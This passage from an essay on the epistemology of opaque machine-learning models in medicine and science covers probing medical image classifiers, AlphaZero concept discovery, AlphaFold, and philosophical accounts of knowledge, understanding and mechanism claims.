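Sex was the easiest characteristic to recover and made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to recover but mattered most, probably because it causes two of the findings, an enlarged heart and fluid buildup.

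The method has two weaknesses. A retrained classifier can replace the missing information with another clue, so a small fall in performance doesn't prove that the original classifier ignored that information. The subtraction was also incomplete, since a more flexible probe could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97. When Kim and colleagues used a more thorough method on five of the characteristics, sex and race still mattered least, but the gap was smaller, with heart failure mattering about five times as much.

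Whether a model uses the information that can be recovered from it matters in practice. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that models perform better for some groups than others because they encode characteristics such as race. If so, removing that information should narrow the gaps. When Kim and colleagues subtracted the information about race, the average gap between racial groups only fell from 0.071 to 0.070. They think the gap reflects differences between the groups in how findings appear and how common they are, though information that the subtraction missed might also contribute.

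Even after a perfect intervention, the researcher would know that a certain combination of 1,024 numbers is associated with being male and affects the score, but not which features of men's X-rays produce that combination.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict the race that patients reported for themselves. On X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even with images from outside the training collection. Radiologists generally believe that this is almost impossible. The team tested one suspected cue after another:

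| Suspected cue | Result |
|---|---|
| Body build | Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 |
| Different diseases | Diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.65 at best |
| Denser bones | Without bone-density information, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95 |
| One part of the image | Removing any one of nine squares did little harm, and a single square was usually almost as good as the whole image |
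| Fine detail or overall shape | Networks still did well after a filter had removed all recognisable anatomy, and beat chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels |

These networks must have used something in the images, since they had nothing else to go on, but Gichoya and colleagues couldn't identify it.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) later investigated whether networks recognise race from the shades of grey rather than from the body's structure. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way staff take an X-ray affects how well a network recognises race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks using heart ultrasound could predict age and sex at other hospitals too, but that their predictions of race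 were less accurate and transferred poorly. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

If part of the cue comes from the X-ray machine's settings, the networks have learned something about how hospitals take X-rays as well as about patients' bodies. A high AUC could come from either, so nobody knows what the recovered information is about until someone can state what the cue is.

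### Sex in the retina

Researchers have got further with the retina. They began with heat maps, which only indicate regions. According to a review, *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, the maps in Poplin's study highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In a later study by Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, the maps also highlighted the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision. These maps don't show how men's vessels differ from women's.

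In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues turned such hints into testable claims. They trained their own network to predict sex, studied its heat maps, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine held up on a second set of images, and five of those held up again on a third. Among other differences, male eyes had a greater total length of blood vessels, more vessel branches, and a darker area around the optic disc. The third set mattered because, if all 14 hypotheses were false, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about half the time.

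The team then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, they could tell male from female eyes no better than chance, and afterwards they did much better. So people can now describe some differences that eye doctors hadn't noticed, and anyone with a set of photographs can check them by measuring vessels. But this doesn't establish that the network used those differences. The heat maps may have led people to look in the right places and find differences that the network ignored. To test whether the network used them, someone would have to alter the vessels in the images, or the matching values inside the network, and see whether the prediction changed.

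### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to recover many human chess concepts from its network, although it was never trained on human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

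A probe needs labels, and nobody can label examples of an unknown concept. The team used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The team looked for a direction v in the network's inner values along which the chosen continuation always scored at least as high as the rejected ones:

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected), at every step

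Here z stands for the network's internal values at a given position. Among the directions that satisfied this condition, the researchers looked for one that relied on as few of those values as possible. To find advanced concepts, they used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first kept only teachable concepts, meaning those that an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples, and removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that resembled patterns in AlphaZero's games more than patterns in human games, and removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that amplifying a concept's direction inside the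 network made AlphaZero's moves fit the concept better, which is evidence that the network uses the concept.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

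In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to draw a black pawn forward, and would retreat it to the grandmaster's square only after the pawn moved. The pawn's advance exposed the black king slightly, enough to justify giving up the queen several moves later.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The lesson may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general, rather than teaching them these particular concepts. A comparison group that studied equally strange but unrelated positions could show whether this happened, though few world champions are available to take part. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, but a medical version would have to judge answers by patients'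 outcomes.

The method also does not produce written descriptions of the concepts. The researchers tried to describe some of them, but warn that their explanations may be incomplete. The grandmasters may therefore have learned something that no one can put into words.

### A candidate sign of Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and the biotechnology company Prima Mente announced a candidate biomarker that they had found by studying a trained model. The model, Pleiades, analyses fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood, and researchers can use it to help detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's researchers found that its predictions depended especially on the lengths of the fragments. They then built a simpler classifier around fragment length and tested it on a separate group of patients.

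Unlike AlphaZero's concepts, fragment length can be put into words. A laboratory can measure it without a neural network, so other researchers have a definite claim to test in their own patients. They may find that the pattern comes from how staff handled the blood samples.

### Whether knowledge requires belief

The traditional analysis of knowledge offers a short argument that none of these models knows anything:

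1. To know something, one must believe it.
2. A believer takes the world to be a certain way and can weigh reasons for and against that view.
3. A chest X-ray classifier only turns images into scores.
4. So the classifier knows nothing.

Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, gives a similar reason for doubting that the traditional analysis applies directly to networks.

Premise 1 has a well-known counterexample. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a man who insists that he has never learned any English history but gives several correct dates when pressed. He thinks he is guessing, but he learned the dates at school and has forgotten the lessons. Radford held that the man knows the dates without believing his answers. Training might similarly leave a network able to give right answers without believing them.

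Many philosophers reply that the man does believe the dates without realising it, or that he doesn't really know them. Even if Radford is right, the man has beliefs about other things and could come to believe these dates too. A chest X-ray classifier has no beliefs, so the case gives little reason to say that the classifier knows anything.

Premise 3 is harder to extend to language models. If a belief is just an inner state that represents something and guides behaviour, then Claude 3.5 Haiku may have had a belief about the patient, because its answer depended on its internal features for pre-eclampsia.

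### Knowing how

Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is true. A witty person knows how to make good jokes but can't state the rules for making them. In Ryle's view, people usually master a practice first and work out its rules later, mainly to teach beginners.

Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, applies this idea to networks. People know how to recognise faces and translate sentences without knowing how they do it, and we find out whether someone has such a skill by watching them perform. Deep networks now perform many such tasks about as well as people, so Gillies concludes that they provide know-how.

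Gillies contrasts know-how with *knowledge with a rationale*, which rests on a wider theory and on independent evidence. His example, from Leibniz, is the rule that day turns into night within 24 hours. The peoples of the ancient Mediterranean had seen this countless times, but the rule fails in the far north. Astronomy explains why the rule usually holds and where it fails. Gillies argues that people can't give a network's result this kind of support if they can't understand the result, so deep learning doesn't in general provide knowledge with a rationale.

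He allows two exceptions. Explanation methods sometimes succeed, and people can learn something about a model from its training data, as Emily Sullivan has argued. Her example is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records but did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of illness. That suggests the network had partly learned to predict from doctors' decisions to order tests. The Alzheimer's case goes further, because a stated pattern lets researchers start looking for a rationale.

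Ryle himself gives the best objection to saying that networks have know-how. He pointed out that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks perfectly, but neither is intelligent. A skilled person is ready to notice and correct mistakes and to learn from other people's. A classifier in daily use makes the same mistake every time it receives the same image, until developers retrain it, so this readiness belongs more to the developers and hospital staff than to the network. Gillies could reply that a performance test is enough for his purpose, which is to decide where to use deep learning. The test would have to be demanding, because the COVID-19 classifiers that relied on shortcuts also performed very well on their own collections.

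### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." On his account, a person relies on many details while attending to the whole they make up. A radiologist relies on faint streaks and shadows to recognize pneumonia, and may be unable to list them. This seems very similar to how a network combines thousands of weak signals into one score.

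Thalmann argues that the resemblance is superficial. A radiologist means something by the whole, whereas a network's combination of details is only the result of mathematical optimisation. A network also has no body, and Polanyi thought that people know through their bodies, as when someone feels the ground at the tip of a walking stick rather than the pressure in their palm. Thalmann adds that being opaque isn't the same as being tacit.

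A network's opacity does not seem to show that it contains hidden knowledge. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network that memorised false labels. It was just as opaque as one trained on true labels, and it contained no knowledge of its subject, tacit or otherwise. But a network that succeeds on new patients has picked up some real regularity, even if Polanyi would not have called this knowing.

The sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge by the reason it remains unstated. *Relational* tacit knowledge is unstated only because nobody has tried to state it or because someone is keeping it secret. *Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is hard for people to state or use as a set of rules because of how human bodies and brains work. *Collective* tacit knowledge, such as how close to stand to a stranger, can be acquired only by taking part in a society. Thalmann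 denies that networks have the collective kind, because training on selected data doesn't make a network answerable to other members of a practice. Collins's other two categories can help us think about what people could get out of a model.

### Knowledge in instruments

Davis Baird argued in *Thing Knowledge* (2004) that scientific instruments bear knowledge, as theories do. In 1821 Michael Faraday built a device in which a wire carrying a current circled a magnet. He sent small working copies to other scientists, who could produce the effect while they still disagreed about its explanation. Baird thinks that the device carried knowledge from one laboratory to another, and that reliable operation is an instrument's counterpart to truth in a theory. On this view, a well-tested classifier could bear knowledge even if it has no beliefs.

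This seems to stretch the word "knowledge" too far. Tree rings carry accurate information about past droughts, but nobody thinks a tree bears knowledge of the weather. Baird can answer that people build and adjust an instrument until it works, which they don't do with trees. This answer fits Faraday, who knew what effect he wanted his device to produce and could see that it did. It fits a classifier less well, because a network that developers have adjusted until it works may be relying on chest drains or the markers in the corner of an X-ray. Such a network performs reliably in one setting, but it is unclear what knowledge it bears.

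Thalmann concludes with a weaker claim than Baird's. He argues that a network is an instrument whose outputs can carry knowledge if people govern it well, but that the competence belongs mainly to the people and institutions that train, test and correct it. This seems about right for image classifiers. It is clearer to say that they contain information, which becomes knowledge when someone has good grounds to believe it.

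### What people could get out of a model

Whether what a model has learned is called "knowledge" makes little difference in a clinic, since a doctor can have good reason to rely on a tested score either way. It matters much more whether people can extract it and check it. Once researchers have stated a pattern, they can test it in other patients, look for its cause, and keep using it after the model is obsolete.

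Some of what models have learned is probably unstated only in Collins's relational sense. The differences between male and female retinas were already visible in photographs, but nobody had measured them. DNA fragment length may turn out to be a similar case.

Other content may be teachable but hard to describe, like the chess concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, so a new concept may need a new word. Medicine has coined such words before, such as "ground-glass opacity", radiologists' term for one kind of faint haze. Trainees learn what it means mostly by looking at examples. A hospital could teach trainees the same way with images that a network scores highly for reasons nobody can name, then test whether their diagnoses match biopsies.

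The hardest content to extract would be a pattern that has no small number of important parts. Suppose an image has 1,000 measurable features, all independent of one another, and each is on average just a tenth of a standard deviation higher in people with a disease. If the values follow bell curves:

one feature alone: AUC ≈ 0.53

ten features added together: AUC ≈ 0.59

all 1,000 added together: AUC ≈ 0.99

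Suppose the complete statement of what a model has learned is a list of 1,000 tiny differences between images. Researchers with enough patients could confirm that every item is accurate, but no radiologist could see the pattern or use the list to explain a diagnosis. Giving the pattern a name would not help, because nobody could point to it in any single image. The race signal that Gichoya and colleagues found in almost every part and version of an X-ray might be of this kind, although nobody has shown that it is.

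## Whether an opaque model can justify claims about how the world works

People who find out what a model has learned may still draw the wrong conclusion about the disease. The pneumonia model of the 1990s, which learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, could suggest three kinds of claim:

- *Case claim*: this patient, who has asthma, is at low risk of dying.
- *Predictive claim*: pneumonia patients with asthma die less often than those without it.
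- *Mechanism claim*: asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

The case claim and the predictive claim could both be true of patients who received the usual care. The mechanism claim was false, because these patients survived thanks to intensive care. A good record in tests can justify a case claim, at least if reliabilists are right, and researchers can check a predictive claim by counting deaths among new patients. But a doctor who wants to change a patient's outcome needs to know what causes it, which neither kind of evidence establishes.

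### Link uncertainty

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that a model's opacity limits what people can learn from it, such as how a disease works, less than *link uncertainty* does. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

She starts with a very simple model by Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are segregated. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent two groups of people. A coin stays if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin will stay when up to 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind.

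This is a *how-possibly explanation*, because it describes one way segregation could arise, even without institutional racism. A *how-actually explanation* identifies what produced segregation in a particular city. To give one, researchers needed evidence that residents moved for this sort of reason, and they found some only many years later. They didn't need to know how the model was coded, because it works just as well with real coins.

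Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies melanoma in photographs of skin, and extensive research already links a mole's appearance to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases partly from doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicts from dating-site photographs whether a person is gay. With five photographs of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, but they also noted that the network responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

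1. The three networks are equally opaque.
2. They differ in how much they help people understand the phenomenon.
3. They differ in the same way in how well evidence links them to it.
4. So link uncertainty, and not opacity, is what limits understanding.

The comparison is good evidence that the link matters. It doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because all three networks are opaque, and opacity could limit all of them. Similarly, if three people eat the same poor diet and only one smokes, comparing their health might reveal the harm of smoking, but it wouldn't show that the diet is harmless.

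The melanoma network is also a doubtful example of a model that provides understanding. A doctor can explain why an irregular mole needs a biopsy, but that explanation comes from dermatology and would be available without the network. In reply to a similar worry, Sullivan says that Schelling's model still explains segregation after evidence has established the link. That seems right for Schelling's model, since anyone can read the proposed mechanism off its rules, but nobody can do this with the melanoma network.

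Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, doubts the comparison with Schelling for a related reason. Schelling's model had a clear mechanism but, at first, little evidence connecting it to real cities. A network trained on patients' data starts with plenty of evidence that its inputs and outputs are correlated in the world, but nobody knows what causes the correlation. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty* and thinks it is the real obstacle to understanding. The term fits the pneumonia model well, since the connection between asthma and survival was never in doubt.

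### Whether opacity still matters

Sullivan's thesis is more controversial if it concerns explanatory understanding, the kind usually sought in medicine, than if it concerns a weaker kind called objectual understanding. Someone can have objectual understanding by grasping connections within a subject, including mere correlations, and an opaque network can easily contribute to that. On the stricter view, explanatory understanding requires a how-actually explanation. Oh and Jin cite Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, who think that how-possibly explanations provide at most the weaker kind.

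Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, explains why the strong form is hard to get. To understand why something happened, a person must have a correct explanation, be justified in accepting it, and be able to reason with it. Beisbart's example is weather forecasting. One team trained networks that did only slightly worse than a leading conventional model, and later networks have done better than conventional ones. Programmers build known laws of fluid motion into a conventional model, so its forecasts follow from premises that also explain the weather. The only premise anyone can state for the network is that tomorrow's weather depends on today's in whatever way the network calculates. The network might contain a law of nature, but scientists usually can't tell, so they can't justifiably accept the explanation or reason with it.

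In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge accepts that link uncertainty matters but thinks Sullivan does not go far enough. People may not know how a complex computer simulation or a network reaches its results, but with a network they may also not know what it has found in the data. In one physics experiment, a network learned to tell whether data from particle collisions came from new or known particles. When the researchers statistically erased the information about certain masses, the network failed, so it had evidently learned to derive those masses from the data.

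The physicists knew what to erase because they already used masses for the same task. Gichoya and colleagues had a harder task because they never identified the cue that reveals race in X-rays. Researchers who don't know which feature a network relies on can't look for evidence that connects it to the disease. Opacity can therefore keep link uncertainty high, so opacity and link uncertainty are not really rival explanations of the same failure.

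In later work, Sullivan still describes opacity as largely an external problem of connecting a model to its target. But she says that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, rather than its inner details. In taking this sensible position, she concedes a good deal to Boge, since people often can't identify those features.

### A reliable model with a faithful explanation

Suppose researchers overcome this problem and find out exactly what a very accurate model relies on. Oh and Jin argue that they would still not be justified in making a mechanism claim. They describe a chain with three parts:

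f ← h\* ← g\*

Here f is the phenomenon, such as the way a disease actually arises, h\* is a model that predicts it, and g\* is an explanation of the model. Each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests of reliability compare the model's outputs with what happens in the world.
2. Tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model.
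3. Neither kind of test examines how the phenomenon produces its outcomes.
4. Two models can therefore pass both kinds of test perfectly, even if only one of them works as the phenomenon does.
5. So passing both does not justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

Suppose A causes a disease, and B, a harmless protein, accompanies A in every patient ever examined. One model predicts the disease from A and another predicts it from B. Both are right about every patient in every hospital, unlike a model that relies on a shortcut and fails at a new hospital. A faithful explanation of the second model shows that it relies on B. A drug company reads this explanation and develops a drug that removes B, which does not cause the disease.

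| Patient | A | B | Actual condition | Model that uses A | Model that uses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, untreated | Present | Present | Ill | Ill | Ill |
| Healthy | Absent | Absent | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| Ill, after a drug removes B | Present | Absent | Ill | Ill | Healthy |
| Ill, after a drug removes A | Absent | Present | Healthy | Healthy | Ill |

The drug cures nobody, but the model that uses B would classify every treated patient as healthy. No number of records like the first two rows would reveal this mistake. Researchers can discover it only by intervening, as in the last two rows. Doctors made a similar mistake when they suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors because those heartbeats predicted death.

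A company whose model happened to use A would reach a true belief about the cause. But it would have the same evidence as the company that was wrong, so Oh and Jin conclude that it would be right by luck and would not know the cause. The doctor who read the misfiled report was in a similar position.

One reply is that developers can build causal assumptions into a model so that its structure has to match the world's. Oh and Jin answer that the support for a claim about mechanism would then come from those assumptions. In an example Beisbart discusses, researchers trained a network on the orbits of planets and showed that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They had designed it to represent forces between pairs of bodies and given it two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", though he considers it a significant achievement. The network did learn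 something from the data that its designers had not put in, so assumptions and data together can support more than either could alone.

Oh and Jin's argument seems sound, but it also applies to interpretable models. Even if the model that used B were a one-line rule that any doctor could read, the company would have no better reason to think that B caused the disease. The additive pneumonia model was easy to read, but it did not explain why asthmatic patients survived. An interpretable model helps researchers see which claims about mechanisms to test, but they still have to test them.

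Freeborn (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that deep-learning systems themselves often understand things. On this account, a system understands a property if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn calls the understanding of current systems "fractured", partly because their internal symbols don't correspond to the parts of the target. The model that relies on B could apparently meet these conditions, since the connection between A and B is a real regularity. A system can understand something in this sense and still be wrong about what would cure the disease.

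### Opaque models in discovery

If claims about mechanisms need independent tests anyway, an opaque model might be harmless as a source of ideas. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, defends this view with a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, where they give reasons to believe it. A chemist may get a good idea from a dream and test it without investigating the dream. Duede argues that opacity causes trouble mainly when people treat a network's outputs as findings in their own right.

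One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe knots with two very different kinds of quantity. Some are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, and others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but had only a vague idea how.

They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, where guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, so there was evidently some connection to find. They then measured how strongly the network's error depended on each input. Three mattered most: a quantity called λ, and the two parts of another quantity, μ. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature.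 After constructing knots that broke their first conjecture, they revised it and proved this theorem, in which c is a constant:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius is another geometric quantity. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope, and it holds for every knot of the relevant kind, including those the network got wrong. Mathematicians can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved.

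The mathematicians' reason to believe the theorem was its proof. They measured the importance of the network's inputs to decide which quantities to investigate. Someone might object that this measurement involved looking inside the network, but the mathematicians could have found the same three quantities more slowly by training networks on different combinations of inputs.

Medicine has no proofs of this kind, so doctors have to use experiments and trials. The Alzheimer's biomarker based on DNA fragment length fits Duede's account so far, since a model suggested it and other laboratories can test it. If they confirm it, they will have shown that fragment length predicts the disease. Further experiments would be needed to find out whether the disease changes the fragments or something else affects both.

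### What AlphaFold's predictions justify

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which often determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. According to Boge, laboratories have determined roughly 300,000 structures by experiment, and AI has now predicted more than 200 million.

Each AlphaFold2 prediction is a claim about the shape of one protein, and the support for it is mainly statistical. In a blind contest in 2020, the organisers held back structures that laboratories had just determined, and many of AlphaFold2's predictions came very close to them. The system also gives a confidence score for each part of a protein chain. The contest results and these scores are good evidence for a typical prediction, but an experiment can show that a particular prediction is wrong, or that the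 protein changes shape when a drug attaches to it.

Whether AlphaFold2 solved "the protein-folding problem" depends on what the phrase means. The Nobel committee reasonably credited its developers with solving the problem of predicting proteins' structures. But Boge points out that people still want to know why a protein folds as it does, which the predictions don't explain. AlphaFold2 may not reach its answers in a way that resembles folding, since it uses information about related proteins that plays no part in the physical process. It compares a protein with its counterparts in other species because positions that change together in evolution are often close together in the folded shape.

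*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* presents the status of the predictions as a trilemma, in which each claim is plausible but they can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be inaccessible to every human being.

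Claim 2 fits some famous cases. Astronomers predicted Neptune's position before anyone had identified it as a planet, but they derived the prediction from a known theory of gravity. No comparable theory of protein folding exists. The paper therefore rejects claim 3. It proposes that AlphaFold embodies a principle of folding that no human knows. It also proposes that this principle can still belong to science as a social enterprise, because scientists check AlphaFold's outputs and use them in further research.

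This solution assumes that AlphaFold has found a principle of folding, and the main evidence for that is the accuracy of its predictions. Oh and Jin's argument shows why accuracy is not enough. The paper acknowledges that AlphaFold might rely on shortcuts that don't reflect how proteins fold in nature, but leaves the issue for a separate investigation.

Rejecting claim 2 looks easier. The paper considers a weaker version, in which good methods for filtering out errors could replace a known principle. It objects that we would learn only what we already know from this, that the outputs are reliable. But a case claim may need only reliability. For example, alchemists who used litmus seem to have known which liquids were acidic.

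### A new class of antibiotics

Drug discovery fits Duede's account better, because researchers have to test a drug before anyone takes it. In 2023 Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues reported a new structural class of antibiotics found with the help of deep learning. They tested 39,312 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and trained networks on the results. The networks then scored about 12 million other compounds. The team also looked for the part of each promising molecule responsible for its high score, and used these parts to group the molecules into classes.

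The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. One class worked against drug-resistant bacteria, and a compound from it reduced infections in mice. Those experiments are the reason to believe this class works, and they would be just as convincing if someone had picked the compounds at random. The networks contributed by making the search short enough to be practical.

The molecular parts supported the prediction that compounds containing them are more likely to be active, but did not show how the compounds kill bacteria. The networks had learned from data on whether bacteria grew and whether human cells survived, and many mechanisms could produce the same data. Further experiments suggested that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient that bacteria maintain across their membranes.

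More recent work has used AI to propose the mechanism as well. In 2025 researchers at McMaster University and MIT described enterololin, a compound that acts against certain gut bacteria. They used DiffDock, a program that predicts how small molecules attach to proteins, to find its likely target. It predicted LolCDE, a group of proteins that these bacteria need to build their outer membrane. The researchers then bred bacteria that resisted the drug and found mutations in the genes for those same proteins. A change in the suspected target had altered the drug's effect, which is the kind of evidence missing from the example of A and B. The prediction saved time, but on its own it would have justified only a plausible guess about the target.

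### When there are too many outputs to check

Duede's answer works as long as someone tests what the model suggests. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, most scientists who use AlphaFold take its structures at face value. A drug company may test the molecules it designs around a predicted structure, but it doesn't normally test the structure. The results are hard to interpret, since a molecule can fail for many reasons unrelated to the protein's shape. Duede mentions protein folding as a case in which opacity prevents people from evaluating the reasons for a result.

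Laboratories could not check all 200 million predictions, because at 15,000 structures a year they would need more than 13,000 years. But they could check a random sample. Suppose they checked 1,000 predictions and found 950 accurate enough for some purpose. The true rate would then probably be between about 93% and 96%. A scientist could reasonably be about 95% confident in a randomly chosen prediction, while knowing that around 10 million of the 200 million were wrong and not knowing which.

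This is validation again, and whether it is good enough depends on the use. A confidence of 95% is plenty for deciding which protein to study next, but if a project needs 20 unchecked structures all to be right, the chance of that is only about 36% (0.95^20), assuming the errors are independent. Such a project has good reason to pay for experiments on the structures that matter most. The validation sample also has to resemble the predictions that people use. The structures that laboratories have already determined may not, since some proteins are much easier to study than others.

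Hospitals face the same limit. If a mammogram looks suspicious, doctors can do further tests and, if necessary, a biopsy, so the model's output serves as a reason to investigate. But most women get a clear result, and doctors can't biopsy them all. They have to rely on the screening method's track record, and may learn of a mistake only from an interval cancer (one diagnosed between screenings). For these women the model's output is effectively the finding, so Duede's distinction does not remove the need for validation.

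Independent tests are more practical for mechanism claims, because each test covers many patients. A hospital would have to test every patient separately to check all of its model's case claims. But a single trial that removed B from a few hundred patients could show that removing it cures nobody, even if the model had diagnosed millions of people correctly.
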